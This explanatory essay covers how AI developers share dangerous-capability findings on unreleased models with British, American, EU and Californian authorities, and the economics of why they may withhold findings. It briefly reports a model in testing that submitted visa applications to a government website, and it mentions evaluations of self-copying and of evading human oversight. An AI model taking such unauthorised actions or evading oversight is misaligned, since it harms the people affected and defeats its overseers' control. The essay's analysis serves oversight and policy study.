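# Sharing safety findings about unreleased AI models with governments

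## What developers tell governments before a model is released

Companies that build advanced AI models test them before release, partly to find out whether a model could help someone cause severe harm. Since 2023, some of these companies have told governments what they found or let government staff run their own tests on unreleased models. Most of this exchange is voluntary, and most of it is confidential. Britain and the United States each have a government institute that tests advanced models. Britain's is the AI Security Institute (AISI). The American institute, part of the Commerce Department, was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until it took a longer name in the autumn of 2026. In the European Union and California, the law also requires certain developers to file reports.

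A dangerous-capability finding is a test result suggesting that a model could help cause severe harm, for example in a cyberattack or work on a biological weapon. Pre-deployment sharing means giving a government such findings, or access to the model itself, before the company deploys the model externally. A consultative forum is a setting where officials and developers exchange findings but the officials have no power to approve or forbid a release. The British and American institutes work this way, unlike the European Commission, which can require a company to withdraw a model.

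Governments want the information early because they would otherwise learn of a model when the public does. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, recalled that only a year earlier a state would first hear of a powerful new model from the company's own announcement. He argued that early warning lets a government prepare its cyber defences and police, and lets its testers set aside time for the model. He also thought it would make a badly aimed crackdown less likely, which gives companies their own reason to want governments warned.

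### Tests and thresholds

Developers cannot tell what a model will be able to do from its design, so they find out mainly by giving it tasks after training. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), a catalogue of company practices that officials compiled for the first international AI safety summit, defines "dangerous capabilities" as the abilities of an AI system to cause significant harm through deliberate misuse or by accident. Its examples include writing code that exploits software flaws, lying effectively, and helping a user troubleshoot the production of a biological weapon. Officials also wanted tests of whether a model could copy itself and run on other computers.

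The tests differ a good deal in cost and strength of evidence. A benchmark is a fixed set of scored tasks that a company can repeat cheaply on every version of a model. In red teaming, people act as adversaries and try to get harmful help from the model. An uplift study compares people who attempt a task with the model's help to people who attempt it without. Belfield likens an uplift study to a randomised trial because it gives better evidence than an automated test but is slower and more expensive.

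A test score means little until someone has decided what score is too high. Developers make this decision in advance by setting capability thresholds, which are levels of capability that require further safeguards or notifications. They publish these thresholds in a safety framework, a policy on which capabilities trigger which safeguards. The UK government wanted thresholds concrete enough that several observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had reached one. In the same document, it acknowledged that the science of evaluation was too young for any fixed set of tests to catch every risk reliably, so it suggested adding a buffer by acting before a model reaches the threshold. For example, a developer worried about a model that completes nearly all of a set of expert hacking tasks might act as soon as a model completes half of them.

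Thresholds can also determine when a developer notifies a government. The UK government proposed two notices. A company would notify the authorities when a model met a threshold and say what safeguards it planned. It would notify them again before deployment, once it had put the safeguards in place and assessed the remaining risk. Officials would therefore learn of the problem while the company could still change its response.

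### One model, from training run to release

A government may first learn about a new model when the company notifies it of a planned training run. According to the UK government's list, the notice would outline the model and give the location of the computers and the maximum compute the company plans to use. (Compute is the amount of calculation that goes into training, usually measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP.) The notice would also include the dangerous capabilities the company predicts and evidence from smaller models that the full run does not carry an unacceptable risk.

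Training can take months, and the company tests intermediate versions of the model. If one is unexpectedly good at finding software flaws, the company may brief officials, perhaps only in a call or meeting. The UK government asked companies to report which dangerous capabilities emerged during training and whether they had expected them. An unexpected capability is a reason to doubt the company's forecast for the rest of the training run, and officials who hear only the test score wouldn't know that the capability was unexpected.

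Once training ends, the heaviest round of testing begins, and the company can put the results in a written report. It can also give government evaluators access to the model. The UK government advised companies to provide this through an interface, without handing over a copy that someone might steal or leak, and to let evaluators fine-tune the model, that is, train it a little further for a particular purpose. It recommended access to versions without safety mitigations too. A public model has usually learned to refuse harmful requests, so an evaluator who tests only that version measures the refusals and the underlying ability together, and cannot tell how much help a user would get after finding a way round the refusals. American practice follows this advice at least in part: according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers frequently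 supply models with reduced or removed safeguards. (NIST is the National Institute of Standards and Technology, CAISI's parent body.)

A company may use a model internally before releasing it, and may never release it. In its catalogue, the UK government treats internal use as a small-scale form of deployment and notes that possessing some models may be dangerous if the company cannot secure them. A government told about a model just before its public release may therefore learn of it well after the company began relying on it.

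### What a report can contain

The fullest early design for a written report came from Mulani and Whittlestone, in *Proposing a Foundation Model Information-Sharing Regime for the UK*, a proposal on the research blog of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). They wrote it in the week that the UK government secured pledges of "early access" from three leading AI companies, and after interviews with policy researchers, officials and company staff. Their "training run report" has two parts. One covers capabilities:

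- the uses the company intends for the model, and its scores on the tasks it should perform;
- every evaluation the company ran and its results, including tests for cyber-offence, weapon design and self-proliferation (a model's spreading of copies of itself);
- the scale of the testing effort, the parties who took part, and the safeguards in force while they tested.

The other part covers compute: the amount, the training time, the number and type of chips, how the chips are connected, and the location and owner of the machines. Officials would use this information mainly to forecast later models. The company would send progressively fuller versions of the report during development, ideally at least a month before training and at least a month before deployment.

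Mulani and Whittlestone gave three reasons for governments to ask companies for reports even when they can test a model themselves. The company may have run evaluations that the government lacks the staff or skill to run. Some facts, such as the compute used to train a model, cannot be learned by using it. And a company can report on a model that is still in training, before there is a finished version to test. These reasons seem right, but officials also need access to the model, because without it they have only the company's word for its results. The proposal therefore treats access as a complement to the report. It envisions companies reporting voluntarily to a single government office, so that they would not have to answer the same request several times. The office's operation would be small, with one policy manager and two subject experts.

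Belfield's list, drawn up in January 2025, concentrates on what a company could disclose before training starts. It overlaps with the GovAI design on compute and location and adds several things:

- the dates on which the company expects training to begin and end;
- a description of the training data, including how much biological sequence data it contains;
- the capability level the company expects, and whether that approaches a risk threshold;
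- its plan for monitoring the model during training;
- its physical, personnel and cyber security measures;
- the internal teams and outside bodies that will test the model, their resources, and how many weeks or months they will have.

Officials can check several of these items against one another. Researchers have found fairly regular relationships, called scaling laws, between a model's performance and the compute and data used to train it. If a company reports a very long training run on a very large cluster but forecasts only a modest gain in capability, the figures are inconsistent, and an official can ask why. Belfield counts this as a main benefit of asking for dates, compute, data and expected capability together. The check is coarse, but officials can make it before the model exists. It is more likely to catch a careless report than a carefully prepared false one, and scaling laws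 are a poor guide to whether a model will be good at a particular subject such as virology.

Not every item needs to go to the same audience. Belfield suggests that a company could state publicly that it considers its security adequate, and tell its home government which of the five security levels devised by the research organisation RAND it has reached. The UK government made a similar distinction for test results, saying that summary results of dangerous-capability tests may be good to report, but that publishing detailed techniques for drawing out the capability could help people who would misuse it. Belfield argues that the burden of reporting is small compared with the cost of a training run, because the company already holds everything on the list. That argument is persuasive about paperwork but doesn't address what a company risks by handing the information over.

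### Findings and incidents

Developers also report to governments when something has gone wrong. *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes this incident reporting from information sharing. It was published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Forum describes information sharing as continuous, usually two-way and dependent on trust, with no particular event triggering it. A developer that briefs an agency on preliminary red-teaming results is sharing information. Incident reporting begins when an event meets a definition. It generally goes one way, from company to authority, and a law or order usually requires it. The Forum distinguishes both from incident response, the work of containing the damage.

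*Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) describes an October 2026 episode in which Anthropic told the State Department that one of its models in testing had submitted 20 visa applications through the department's public website. White House officials responded that notification and repair of such incidents "is not optional" for any AI company, without saying what penalty would follow a failure to notify. Their statement concerned incidents, which differ from dangerous-capability findings. If a company's tests show that an unreleased model could break into a bank, but the model has not broken into anything, the company has a dangerous-capability finding and no incident. This distinction does not depend on whether the model has been released, because a model still in testing can cause an incident.

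In its catalogue, the UK government groups near-misses with incidents and asks companies to report both to the authorities. The Frontier Model Forum would instead have companies share most near-misses voluntarily, because it thinks broad mandatory triggers make serious reports harder to notice and discourage early warnings. It adds that companies will limit what they say in a sharing forum if taking part exposes them to reporting duties. The Forum's members are the companies that would bear those duties, so its preference for narrow ones is unsurprising. The distinction between incidents and other safety information does not depend on that interest, however, and California's legislators also drew it, with one provision for incidents and another for risk assessments.

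### From the 2023 commitments to Seoul

In July 2023, seven American companies made voluntary commitments at the White House to test their models internally and externally, and to share information on dangerous or emergent capabilities with governments and one another. This was the first general promise to tell governments about dangerous capabilities. The UK government's October 2023 catalogue of nine processes took six of them from the July commitments, including model reporting and information sharing. According to the catalogue, governments were still working out which authority should receive the information.

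President Biden made part of the promise mandatory on 30 October 2023 with Executive Order 14110. The order required companies training the largest models, provisionally those above 10^26 FLOP, to tell the federal government about their training runs, their protection of the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and the results of their red-team tests. In September 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule requiring regular reports. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the bureau finalized the rule. Belfield's paper, from the same month, still treats the requirement as current.

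Between those dates, at the Seoul summit of May 2024, sixteen companies from several countries signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. In Commitment VII, they promised to be transparent with the public about how they carried out the other commitments, except where this would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the benefit. Information they could not publish should still go to "trusted actors, including their respective home governments or appointed body, as appropriate". The commitment sets no deadline, does not list what to share, and lets each company decide what is "appropriate". Belfield wrote his list to fill part of that gap.

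### The channels in November 2026

The table lists the main ways a government can now learn about a model before its release, or about a model that a company uses only internally.

| Who reports | To whom | When | Voluntary or required | What the recipient may do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic | US institute (CAISI, now CAISSI) | Before and after release; agreements of August 2024, renegotiated by May 2026 | Voluntary, by agreement | Test and give feedback; no power to block a release |
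| Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI | US institute (CAISI, now CAISSI) | Before and after release; agreements of May 2026 | Voluntary, by agreement | Test and give feedback; no power to block a release |
| Developers that have agreed to testing, Microsoft among them | UK AISI | As agreed, often before release | Voluntary, by agreement | Test and advise; no power to block a release |
| Providers of the largest general-purpose models | European Commission | Within two weeks of meeting the legal criterion, or of knowing that the model will meet it | Required | Demand information, evaluate the model, require its restriction or withdrawal |
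| Signatories of the EU Code of Practice | The Commission's AI Office | By release, with a possible delay of 15 business days for the full report | Required of signatories; signing is voluntary | As in the row above |
| Large frontier developers under California's SB 53 | California Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | Required | Receive the summary; the state attorney general may seek penalties for failure to file |

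The American agreements are the broadest of the voluntary channels. OpenAI and Anthropic announced theirs in August 2024, and CAISI has since renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. The original agreements already covered joint safety assessments and research on reducing risks, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined on 5 May 2026. According to NIST, the agreements allow evaluation before and after release, support testing in classified settings, and let evaluators from other agencies take part. The TRAINS Taskforce, a group of specialists from across the government, gives regular feedback. NIST's announcement does not mention developers notifying the government of training runs, which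 both the UK government and GovAI's researchers had wanted as the first step.

By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on advanced models that were still unreleased. The channel is therefore in regular use, but it is unclear how often the institute saw a model in time to influence its release, because NIST does not divide the count into tests before and after deployment. The agreements give officials no veto over releases, though their reviews could affect how and when a model comes out (Washington Examiner, *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government*, 2026). In August 2026, the White House completed a further voluntary framework covering models' hacking abilities, under Executive Order 14409 (Stanciuc, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, 2026).

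The institute that companies made these agreements with has changed since May. It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The name is in keeping with a September 2026 executive order that, as Arnold & Porter's *What’s In A Name?* (2026) explains, requires federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reports that CAISSI has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, and no permanent head. It has stopped publishing its research. Two anonymous former officials told AP that the White House had recently asked CAISSI staff to report informally to a White House office. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI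 officials there. AP does not report that any of the five agreements has ended, but companies that agreed to show their models to a technical body within a standards agency may now be showing them to people who in practice answer to the White House.

Britain's AISI also tests by agreement and has no regulatory powers. Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI* noted that Microsoft announced an agreement with AISI alongside the American one. Earlier, in November 2024, the British and American institutes published joint results from testing a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. They tested its biological, cyber and software-development abilities and its safeguards. In January 2025 Belfield still expected a British bill on frontier AI that might make some reporting compulsory, but the UK government's AI update of September 2026 lists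 no such bill.

A developer's first duty in the European Union is to report large models. Under Articles 51 and 52 of the EU AI Act, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks once its model has "high-impact capabilities", or once the provider knows that it will have them. The law presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Companies budget compute in advance, so the two weeks can begin before training has finished. The Commission learns from the notice that a large model exists or soon will, but learns little about what the model can do.

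Companies that sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, undertake to send the AI Office their test results in a Safety and Security Model Report by the time they put a model on the market. The report also describes the model, the risk assessment and the safeguards, and justifies the decision to release. A signatory acting in good faith may send an interim version first and the full one up to 15 business days later, so officials may not see the complete findings until three weeks after release. Mulani and Whittlestone had asked for governments to receive them a month before release. Companies that don't sign must still assess and reduce serious risks under the EU's AI Act, and show by other means that they have done so. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Act set August 2026 as the date from which the Commission could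 fine providers of such models.

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, covers models that a company uses internally. It applies to developers with annual revenue above 500 million dollars that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. They must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of such models every three months, unless they set another reasonable schedule and notify the office. The office cannot forbid that use or delay a release. It receives only the summary of each assessment, so how much officials learn about a finding depends largely on how the company summarises it. Companies must also report incidents, generally within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

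## Why a developer may hold a finding back

In the voluntary channels, the developer decides which findings officials see. Reporting carries risks for the company, and these are often greatest for the findings officials most want to see. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) lists four deterrents: exposure of intellectual property, damage to reputation, legal liability, and the prospect that competitors will not report. Three of the paper's ten authors did the work at Google DeepMind, so the list probably reflects some inside knowledge.

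### What reporting costs

That list leaves out delay, which may be the most immediate drawback of sharing a finding. Officials who hear of a serious finding may want to repeat the tests or ask for stronger safeguards. They can't block the launch, but a company that launches before they finish will find it hard to defend itself if something goes wrong. If a competitor is about to release a similar model, a company that waits a few weeks can lose customers.

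A report can also give away trade secrets. To interpret a test result, officials may need to know how the company drew the capability out of the model, or what went into training it, which competitors would also like to know. Giving officials the model itself is riskier. In 2023, according to TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025), British officials asked leading developers for their model weights, and the companies refused. The companies had spent millions protecting their models from theft, and giving the weights to one government would invite requests from others, including undemocratic ones. Officials soon realised they could run the tests they wanted through a chat interface. They dropped the request and privately conceded it had been a mistake.

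Secrets that a company shares only with a government may still reach a rival if official computers are breached, an official says too much in a briefing, or someone who knows the secrets changes jobs. AISI has recruited well-known researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They are well qualified to judge a model, but some will have former colleagues at companies that compete with its developer. Laws on confidential business information reduce this risk but do not remove it.

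A developer may hold a finding back for fear of legal liability, because a report is dated evidence of what the company knew. Suppose a developer tells officials in March that its model gives useful help with malware, then releases the model in April. If a hospital hit by such malware sues in June, its lawyers can much more easily show that the company foresaw the danger. Staying silent protects the company less than it might hope, because a court can order it to produce its internal test records. Concealment also carries its own legal risk. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) cites litigation over non-disclosure against makers of drugs, medical devices, cars and tobacco.

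A developer may hold a finding back because it would bring bad publicity if it got out. This risk falls mostly on the developers that look hardest for problems, since a company that tests thoroughly and reports everything will have more alarming results than one that barely tests. This is partly why developers care whether their competitors report too. Kolt and colleagues suggested that companies pay a deposit when they join a reporting scheme and get it back gradually as they take part in good faith.

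Reporting to several governments multiplies the work. CEPA, a think tank in Washington, warns that companies could face a patchwork of overlapping national evaluations. A developer may also fear that disclosing a finding will lead to stricter rules.

### What a developer gets in return

Government testers can find weaknesses that a company's own staff missed. The British government says AISI's findings lead to "tangible changes" in models before deployment, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a page on Parallel Parliament, a website that republishes parliamentary records. But TIME reported in January 2025 that AISI often did not disclose its results or whether companies had acted on them, and concluded that the institute had not yet proved that its testing made models safer.

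Some help is available only from governments. A company's staff can check a model's answers against a virology textbook, but generally not against classified knowledge of weapons, which they are not allowed to see. CEPA cites access to national security information as one reason government institutes are useful to developers. Developers could also learn from each other. Kolt and colleagues proposed sharing companies' findings only with companies that contribute their own, so that a developer would lose something by staying out.

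Goodwill is harder to measure. Officials who trust a company may consult it before they write rules. Companies also get some public credit. OpenAI and Anthropic both mentioned AISI's pre-release tests in the documents they released with o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so they probably did not see the testing as an embarrassment.

A developer gets most of these benefits simply by taking part, but most of the drawbacks come from reporting a bad result. It can therefore welcome government testers and share a good deal with them, yet still have a reason to withhold its worst finding.

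### Why silence can be informative

Economists have studied a similar problem since the early 1980s, mainly by asking when a seller will reveal what it knows about its product. In 1981 Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of what is now called the unravelling argument, which implies that, under certain conditions, sellers will disclose what they know without being compelled to.

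To apply it here, give every finding a severity s between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. The developer's standing with the government is 1 minus the severity that officials believe the finding has. Assume that officials know a finding exists, that the developer can prove how severe it is, and that reporting is free.

If every developer stayed silent, officials would assume the average severity, 0.5, and give every developer a standing of 0.5. A developer whose finding had a severity of 0.3 could raise its standing to 0.7 by reporting it, and every other developer below 0.5 would also gain by reporting. Once they had all reported, officials would infer that the remaining findings had severities between 0.5 and 1, with an average of 0.75. Developers below 0.75 would then gain by reporting too, which would raise the average among the silent to 0.875. This would continue until everyone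 had reported, except perhaps a developer with the worst possible finding, whose severity officials could infer from its silence.

Robert Verrecchia showed in 1983 that even a small cost of disclosure stops this process partway. Let reporting cost c, in the same units as standing. A developer that reports ends up with 1 − s − c. If developers withhold everything above some threshold t, officials who hear nothing will assume a severity halfway between t and 1, which leaves a silent developer with a standing of (1 − t)/2. A developer exactly at the threshold does equally well either way:

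1 − t − c = (1 − t)/2, which gives t = 1 − 2c.

At c = 0.1 the threshold is 0.8, so developers withhold the worst fifth of findings. Officials correctly take silence to mean an average severity of about 0.9, but they still don't know whether to prepare for a cyberattack or a pathogen. At c = 0.5 developers report nothing.

In Verrecchia's model, the cost of disclosure is the same for every finding, but a severe finding is more likely to delay a launch or end up in court. If the cost is instead 0.2 times the severity, it still averages 0.1, but the severity above which developers withhold a finding falls to about 0.71, and they withhold 29% of findings instead of 20%.

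### When officials don't know whether a finding exists

Ronald Dye found another obstacle in 1985, which does not depend on any cost of reporting. Suppose there are even odds that a developer has tested its model and has a finding. An untested model's severity is unknown, averaging 0.5, and its developer cannot prove that it has no result. Officials who hear nothing therefore cannot tell whether the developer has no finding or is withholding one.

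A developer with a finding will report it only if it is less severe than officials would otherwise assume. The threshold t is therefore equal to the average severity behind silence. Half of all developers have not tested. A further share of (1 − t)/2 have a result above t, and those results average (1 + t)/2. Together they give:

t = [½ × ½ + (1 − t)/2 × (1 + t)/2] ÷ [½ + (1 − t)/2].

This simplifies to t² − 4t + 2 = 0, whose solution between 0 and 1 is 2 − √2, or about 0.59. Developers withhold every finding above that level, some 41% of the total, although reporting takes no money or effort. About seven in ten silent developers have no result, and the rest are withholding one. This hurts untested developers, because officials treat their models as somewhat more dangerous than they are on average.

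Officials can reduce withholding by finding out whether a test took place, even if they don't learn the result. If they are 90% sure that the developer has a finding, it withholds only the worst 24%, and at 99% it withholds the worst 9%. Developers withhold much more if officials treat an untested model as harmless. When officials think there is a 50% chance that the developer has a finding, that assumption lowers the threshold for withholding to 0.27, and developers withhold nearly three quarters of their findings. A reporting cost also increases withholding. At the same 50% chance, but without that assumption, a cost of 0.1 leads developers to withhold about 52%.

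### How well the assumptions fit AI

Nobody has measured how much reporting a finding would hurt a real AI developer, so these percentages are only illustrations. They show the direction of each factor's effect, and even that depends on assumptions that only partly fit AI.

How much officials know varies by company. The largest developers have published safety frameworks that commit them to testing, so their silence about a new flagship model should worry officials. By contrast, a government may not know that a smaller developer's model exists. Even at a large company, officials may know that testing took place but not whether it covered, say, the ability to evade human oversight.

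The treatment of proof in the examples above is less realistic, because a developer either proves the true severity or says nothing. In practice, test results depend on how hard the testers tried to draw out the capability, so a company can report a reassuring score from a weak test, with or without meaning to mislead. Kolt and colleagues list inaccurate and incomplete reports among the main threats to any reporting scheme.

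The argument also assumes that developers value their standing with the government. If a company values it half as much, the same reporting cost matters twice as much by comparison, and at c = 0.1 developers withhold the worst two fifths of findings instead of the worst fifth. TIME reported that British officials thought it far more important to keep the developers cooperative than to antagonise them, because AISI depended on them for access. Officials in that position have few ways to penalise a developer for withholding findings.

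The examples also leave out some reasons to share findings, so they are probably too pessimistic. Some people at AI companies want to prevent harm regardless of how it affects the company's standing. A company that deals with the same officials for years will lose their trust if they discover after release that it concealed a capability. And although a finding that a model is unusually good at hacking is worrying, it also advertises how capable the model is.

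### A duty to report may discourage testing

Making reporting compulsory, so that developers cannot withhold their worst findings, can discourage the research that produces those findings. Polinsky and Shavell showed why with an economic model in which a firm chooses whether to pay for research into its own product's risks, and consumers buy less if they believe the product is dangerous. If disclosure is voluntary, the firm publishes good news and withholds bad news. A duty to disclose makes it publish both, so the research is worth less to the firm and fewer firms pay for it.

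In the example with even odds, a developer that is free to stay silent gains about 0.17 in standing, on average, by testing, because any result below 0.59 improves its standing and a worse result leaves it unchanged. If the developer must report every result, the good and bad ones cancel out, and testing gains it nothing on average. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, firms with a duty to disclose still get some value from research, because knowing the risk helps them set a better price, but they always get less than under voluntary disclosure.

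Polinsky and Shavell found that a duty to disclose brings out bad news that firms would have buried, but whether this outweighs the lost research depends on the case. They noted that the problem would disappear if a government could perfectly regulate how much research firms do. It also doesn't arise under strict liability, where the firm pays for all harm regardless of how careful it was, because consumers who expect full compensation don't need to know the risk. That exception helps little with catastrophic risks from AI, since the damage could exceed everything the company owns.

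Kolt and colleagues raise the same concern about AI developers as a possibility, without evidence that it has happened. A duty to report is unlikely to end basic testing, because a company needs to know what its product can do. Expensive, optional tests, such as a long uplift study that may well produce an embarrassing result, seem more likely to be dropped. The EU requires developers to assess serious risks as well as report them, which offers some protection, but how much depends on how much testing officials demand.

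### How companies scored on the White House commitments

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) provides the most systematic evidence on what developers have actually shared. It covers the seven companies that made the July 2023 commitments and nine that signed later. The researchers split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for proof of each in documents the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two of them, working separately, scored every company. They agreed on about three quarters of the 480 scores and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

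The average company met 53% of the indicators. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Apple came last with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies.

Only OpenAI and Anthropic scored for sharing information with governments, based on their 2024 agreements with the American institute. All 16 companies belonged to a consortium that the institute set up, but Wang and colleagues did not count membership as government sharing because they found no evidence that members used the consortium to pass on non-public information. Nine companies met the separate indicator for sharing information with other companies.

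The low figure of two out of 16 measures public proof of sharing, which is a poor guide to confidential sharing. Google scored zero on this indicator although AISI had tested its Gemini Ultra model before release. That test became public only in January 2025, when TIME reported it, citing three people with knowledge of the matter. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that companies may lack the authority to disclose what they have shared with a government. The indicator can also overstate sharing, because an agreement that permits access does not prove that a company shared any particular finding.

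### The disputes over British access

In May 2023 the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, persuaded the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic to let his government test their models before release. When he announced the deal in June, his officials were still working out what "early or priority access" meant, according to TIME. Besides the weights, officials worried about surveillance, because AISI would be testing models on the companies' own computers. Some researchers feared that a company could watch the tests and adjust its model to pass them. The companies agreed to keep no logs of the tests and to let individual testers remain anonymous.

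Members of Parliament soon asked whether the promise was being kept. Parallel Parliament's *Oral Answers to Questions Debate* (2024) records that in April 2024 Greg Clark, who chaired the House of Commons technology committee, asked whether AISI had seen the models developers were about to release. The technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, answered that the institute was testing models before and after deployment, but that she could not go into specifics. Clark's committee later reported that some developers had not given AISI access before release. Rowe's *MPs on AI* reports that the committee urged the next government to identify any that had refused. Both accounts could be accurate, because companies were giving access to some models and not others. By January 2025 AISI had tested 16 models, and TIME named three that the institute had tested before launch: Gemini Ultra, o1 and Claude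 3.5 Sonnet.

The best-documented dispute concerns Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google released on 25 March 2025 without a safety report. In April, Fortune (2025) asked whether the British or American institute had tested the model, and Google's spokesperson did not address the question. Google published a short report 22 days after the release and a fuller one on 28 April, which mentioned outside testers but did not name them.

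In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. PauseAI (2025), the campaign group that organised the letter, quotes the promises it says Google broke, which were to test models "before deploying" them, with independent evaluators "as appropriate", and to disclose how governments were involved. Google replied that it was fulfilling its commitments and that Gemini 2.5 had undergone rigorous checks, "including by UK AISI". It also told TIME that it had given AISI the model only after the March release.

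Whether Google broke its commitments depends largely on what counts as deployment. In April a Google executive had said that the March version was "experimental" and that a safety report would follow at the full launch. The signatories objected that anyone could use it. They have the better argument, because Google had offered the model to all of its hundreds of millions of free users. But the words "as appropriate" leave Google some room on outside testing, and the commitments did not define deployment. The signatories therefore asked Google to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it. OpenAI also relied on its own definition that year when it declined to publish a safety report for GPT-4.1 because it was "not a frontier model", according to Nolan (2025), *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*.

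The British government avoided taking sides. In July 2025, a member of Parliament asked for an assessment of Google's compliance. According to Parallel Parliament's *Google* (2025), the minister Feryal Clark replied that the government expected all signatories to stand by their agreements, and she welcomed Google's latest safety framework. Nothing in her answer suggested that Google had lost standing with the government over Gemini 2.5 Pro.

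### Access since then

Access has widened since these disputes. According to a parliamentary question from January 2026, Google gave AISI its next major model, Gemini 3, before release. Microsoft's agreement with AISI covers evaluating high-risk capabilities and testing safeguards. In May 2026, according to Westminster Brief, the government told Parliament that AISI had engaged with all the frontier companies before they deployed models, including with Anthropic on its Mythos model. "Engaged with" could mean anything from a conversation to a full round of tests. With Google's and Microsoft's American agreements, at least four of the 16 companies that Wang and colleagues scored would probably now earn the point for government sharing.

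The British government still does not publish a list of who takes part in its testing. In the January question, the minister, Kanishka Narayan, was also asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given AISI their latest models before release. Narayan replied that the government does not give a "running commentary" on models being tested, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Customers, investors and most members of Parliament therefore don't know which companies have given AISI access, although AISI does, so a company that refuses risks little with them unless someone leaks the refusal.

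## Whether reporting a finding creates an expectation of action

Even when officials cannot block a release, reporting a finding can lead people to expect that the developer will add safeguards or delay the model, that the government will respond, and that officials will treat the next developer with the same finding in the same way. Courts would enforce very few of these expectations, but a developer will still try to anticipate them when deciding whether to report.

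### Where the expectations come from

A developer that reports a crossed threshold creates an expectation that it will follow its own published policy. *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* (Pistillo and Stix, 2024) points out that companies that signed the Seoul commitments promised to set out "explicit processes they intend to follow" if a model's risks reach their thresholds. Officials can look up these processes and ask whether the company is following them. In its 2024 policy, Anthropic undertook to notify the US government if a model needed stronger protections than its second level of safeguards, so a notice would mean that stronger protections were due. OpenAI's framework at the time included no such commitment, and Google DeepMind was still considering one.

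This expectation depends on the policy, which the company can rewrite. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Officials who received the same finding before and after this change could have drawn different conclusions about what Anthropic would do.

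The expectation of action also depends heavily on how close the finding is to a threshold. Pistillo and Stix want developers to report "precursory capabilities", the simpler skills that a model must have before it can acquire a dangerous one. For example, a model has to understand that people oversee it before it can reason about evading them. Reporting such an early sign creates little expectation of a delay, because the company's policy does not yet require anything. Developers should therefore find these reports easier to make, and officials get time to prepare. Pistillo and Stix argue that developers now share information too late for the recipients to reduce the risk.

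People may also expect the government to act. In Kolt and colleagues' reporting scheme, the recipients decide on technical, organisational and policy responses, and national security experts might propose further tests or other measures. Officials who have been told of a danger can't plead ignorance, so they have to explain why if they do nothing. For example, the US Securities and Exchange Commission received six substantive complaints about Bernard Madoff's investment business between 1992 and his confession in December 2008. Those complaints made its failure to uncover the fraud much harder to excuse, and in 2009 the agency's own inspector general published a long report on that failure.

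An official who receives a safety finding risks more by doing nothing than by asking for a delay. If she asks for a delay and the model turns out to be harmless, the company bears the cost and few outsiders hear about it. If she does nothing and an attack follows, investigators will find the report in her files. This should push officials to ask for something, even if only another round of tests. But officials at an institute that relies on voluntary access have a reason to hold back, because they need the developer's goodwill to see its next model. A developer might prefer to brief officials by telephone, which leaves less of a record, but it would then have less proof that it had warned them.

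The first response to a particular kind of finding can become a precedent. If officials ask one developer for a three-week delay because its model did well on a hacking test, that developer will want them to ask the same of its competitors. Treating the next case alike is hard because models with the same score can pose different risks. Testers may have needed much less effort to get that score from a competitor's model, which suggests the model is more capable, or the competitor may have stronger safeguards. A developer that agreed to a delay also usually cannot check whether its competitors got the same request, because these requests are confidential.

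### What courts would enforce

In private disputes, American courts can use estoppel to stop someone from going back on a statement that another person reasonably relied on, but they hardly ever apply it against the federal government. In *Federal Crop Insurance Corp. v. Merrill* (1947), a government insurer's local agent had told Idaho farmers that their reseeded wheat was insurable, although a regulation excluded it. Drought destroyed the crop, and the Supreme Court let the insurer refuse to pay. In *Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond* (1990), the Court observed that it had reversed every finding of estoppel against the government that it had reviewed. It has never ruled out estoppel altogether, but lower courts usually demand proof of "affirmative misconduct", which is much worse than bad advice. So if an official at the American institute tells a developer that nobody will take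 a finding further, the developer can't count on that assurance to bind the Commerce Department, let alone another agency or the next president.

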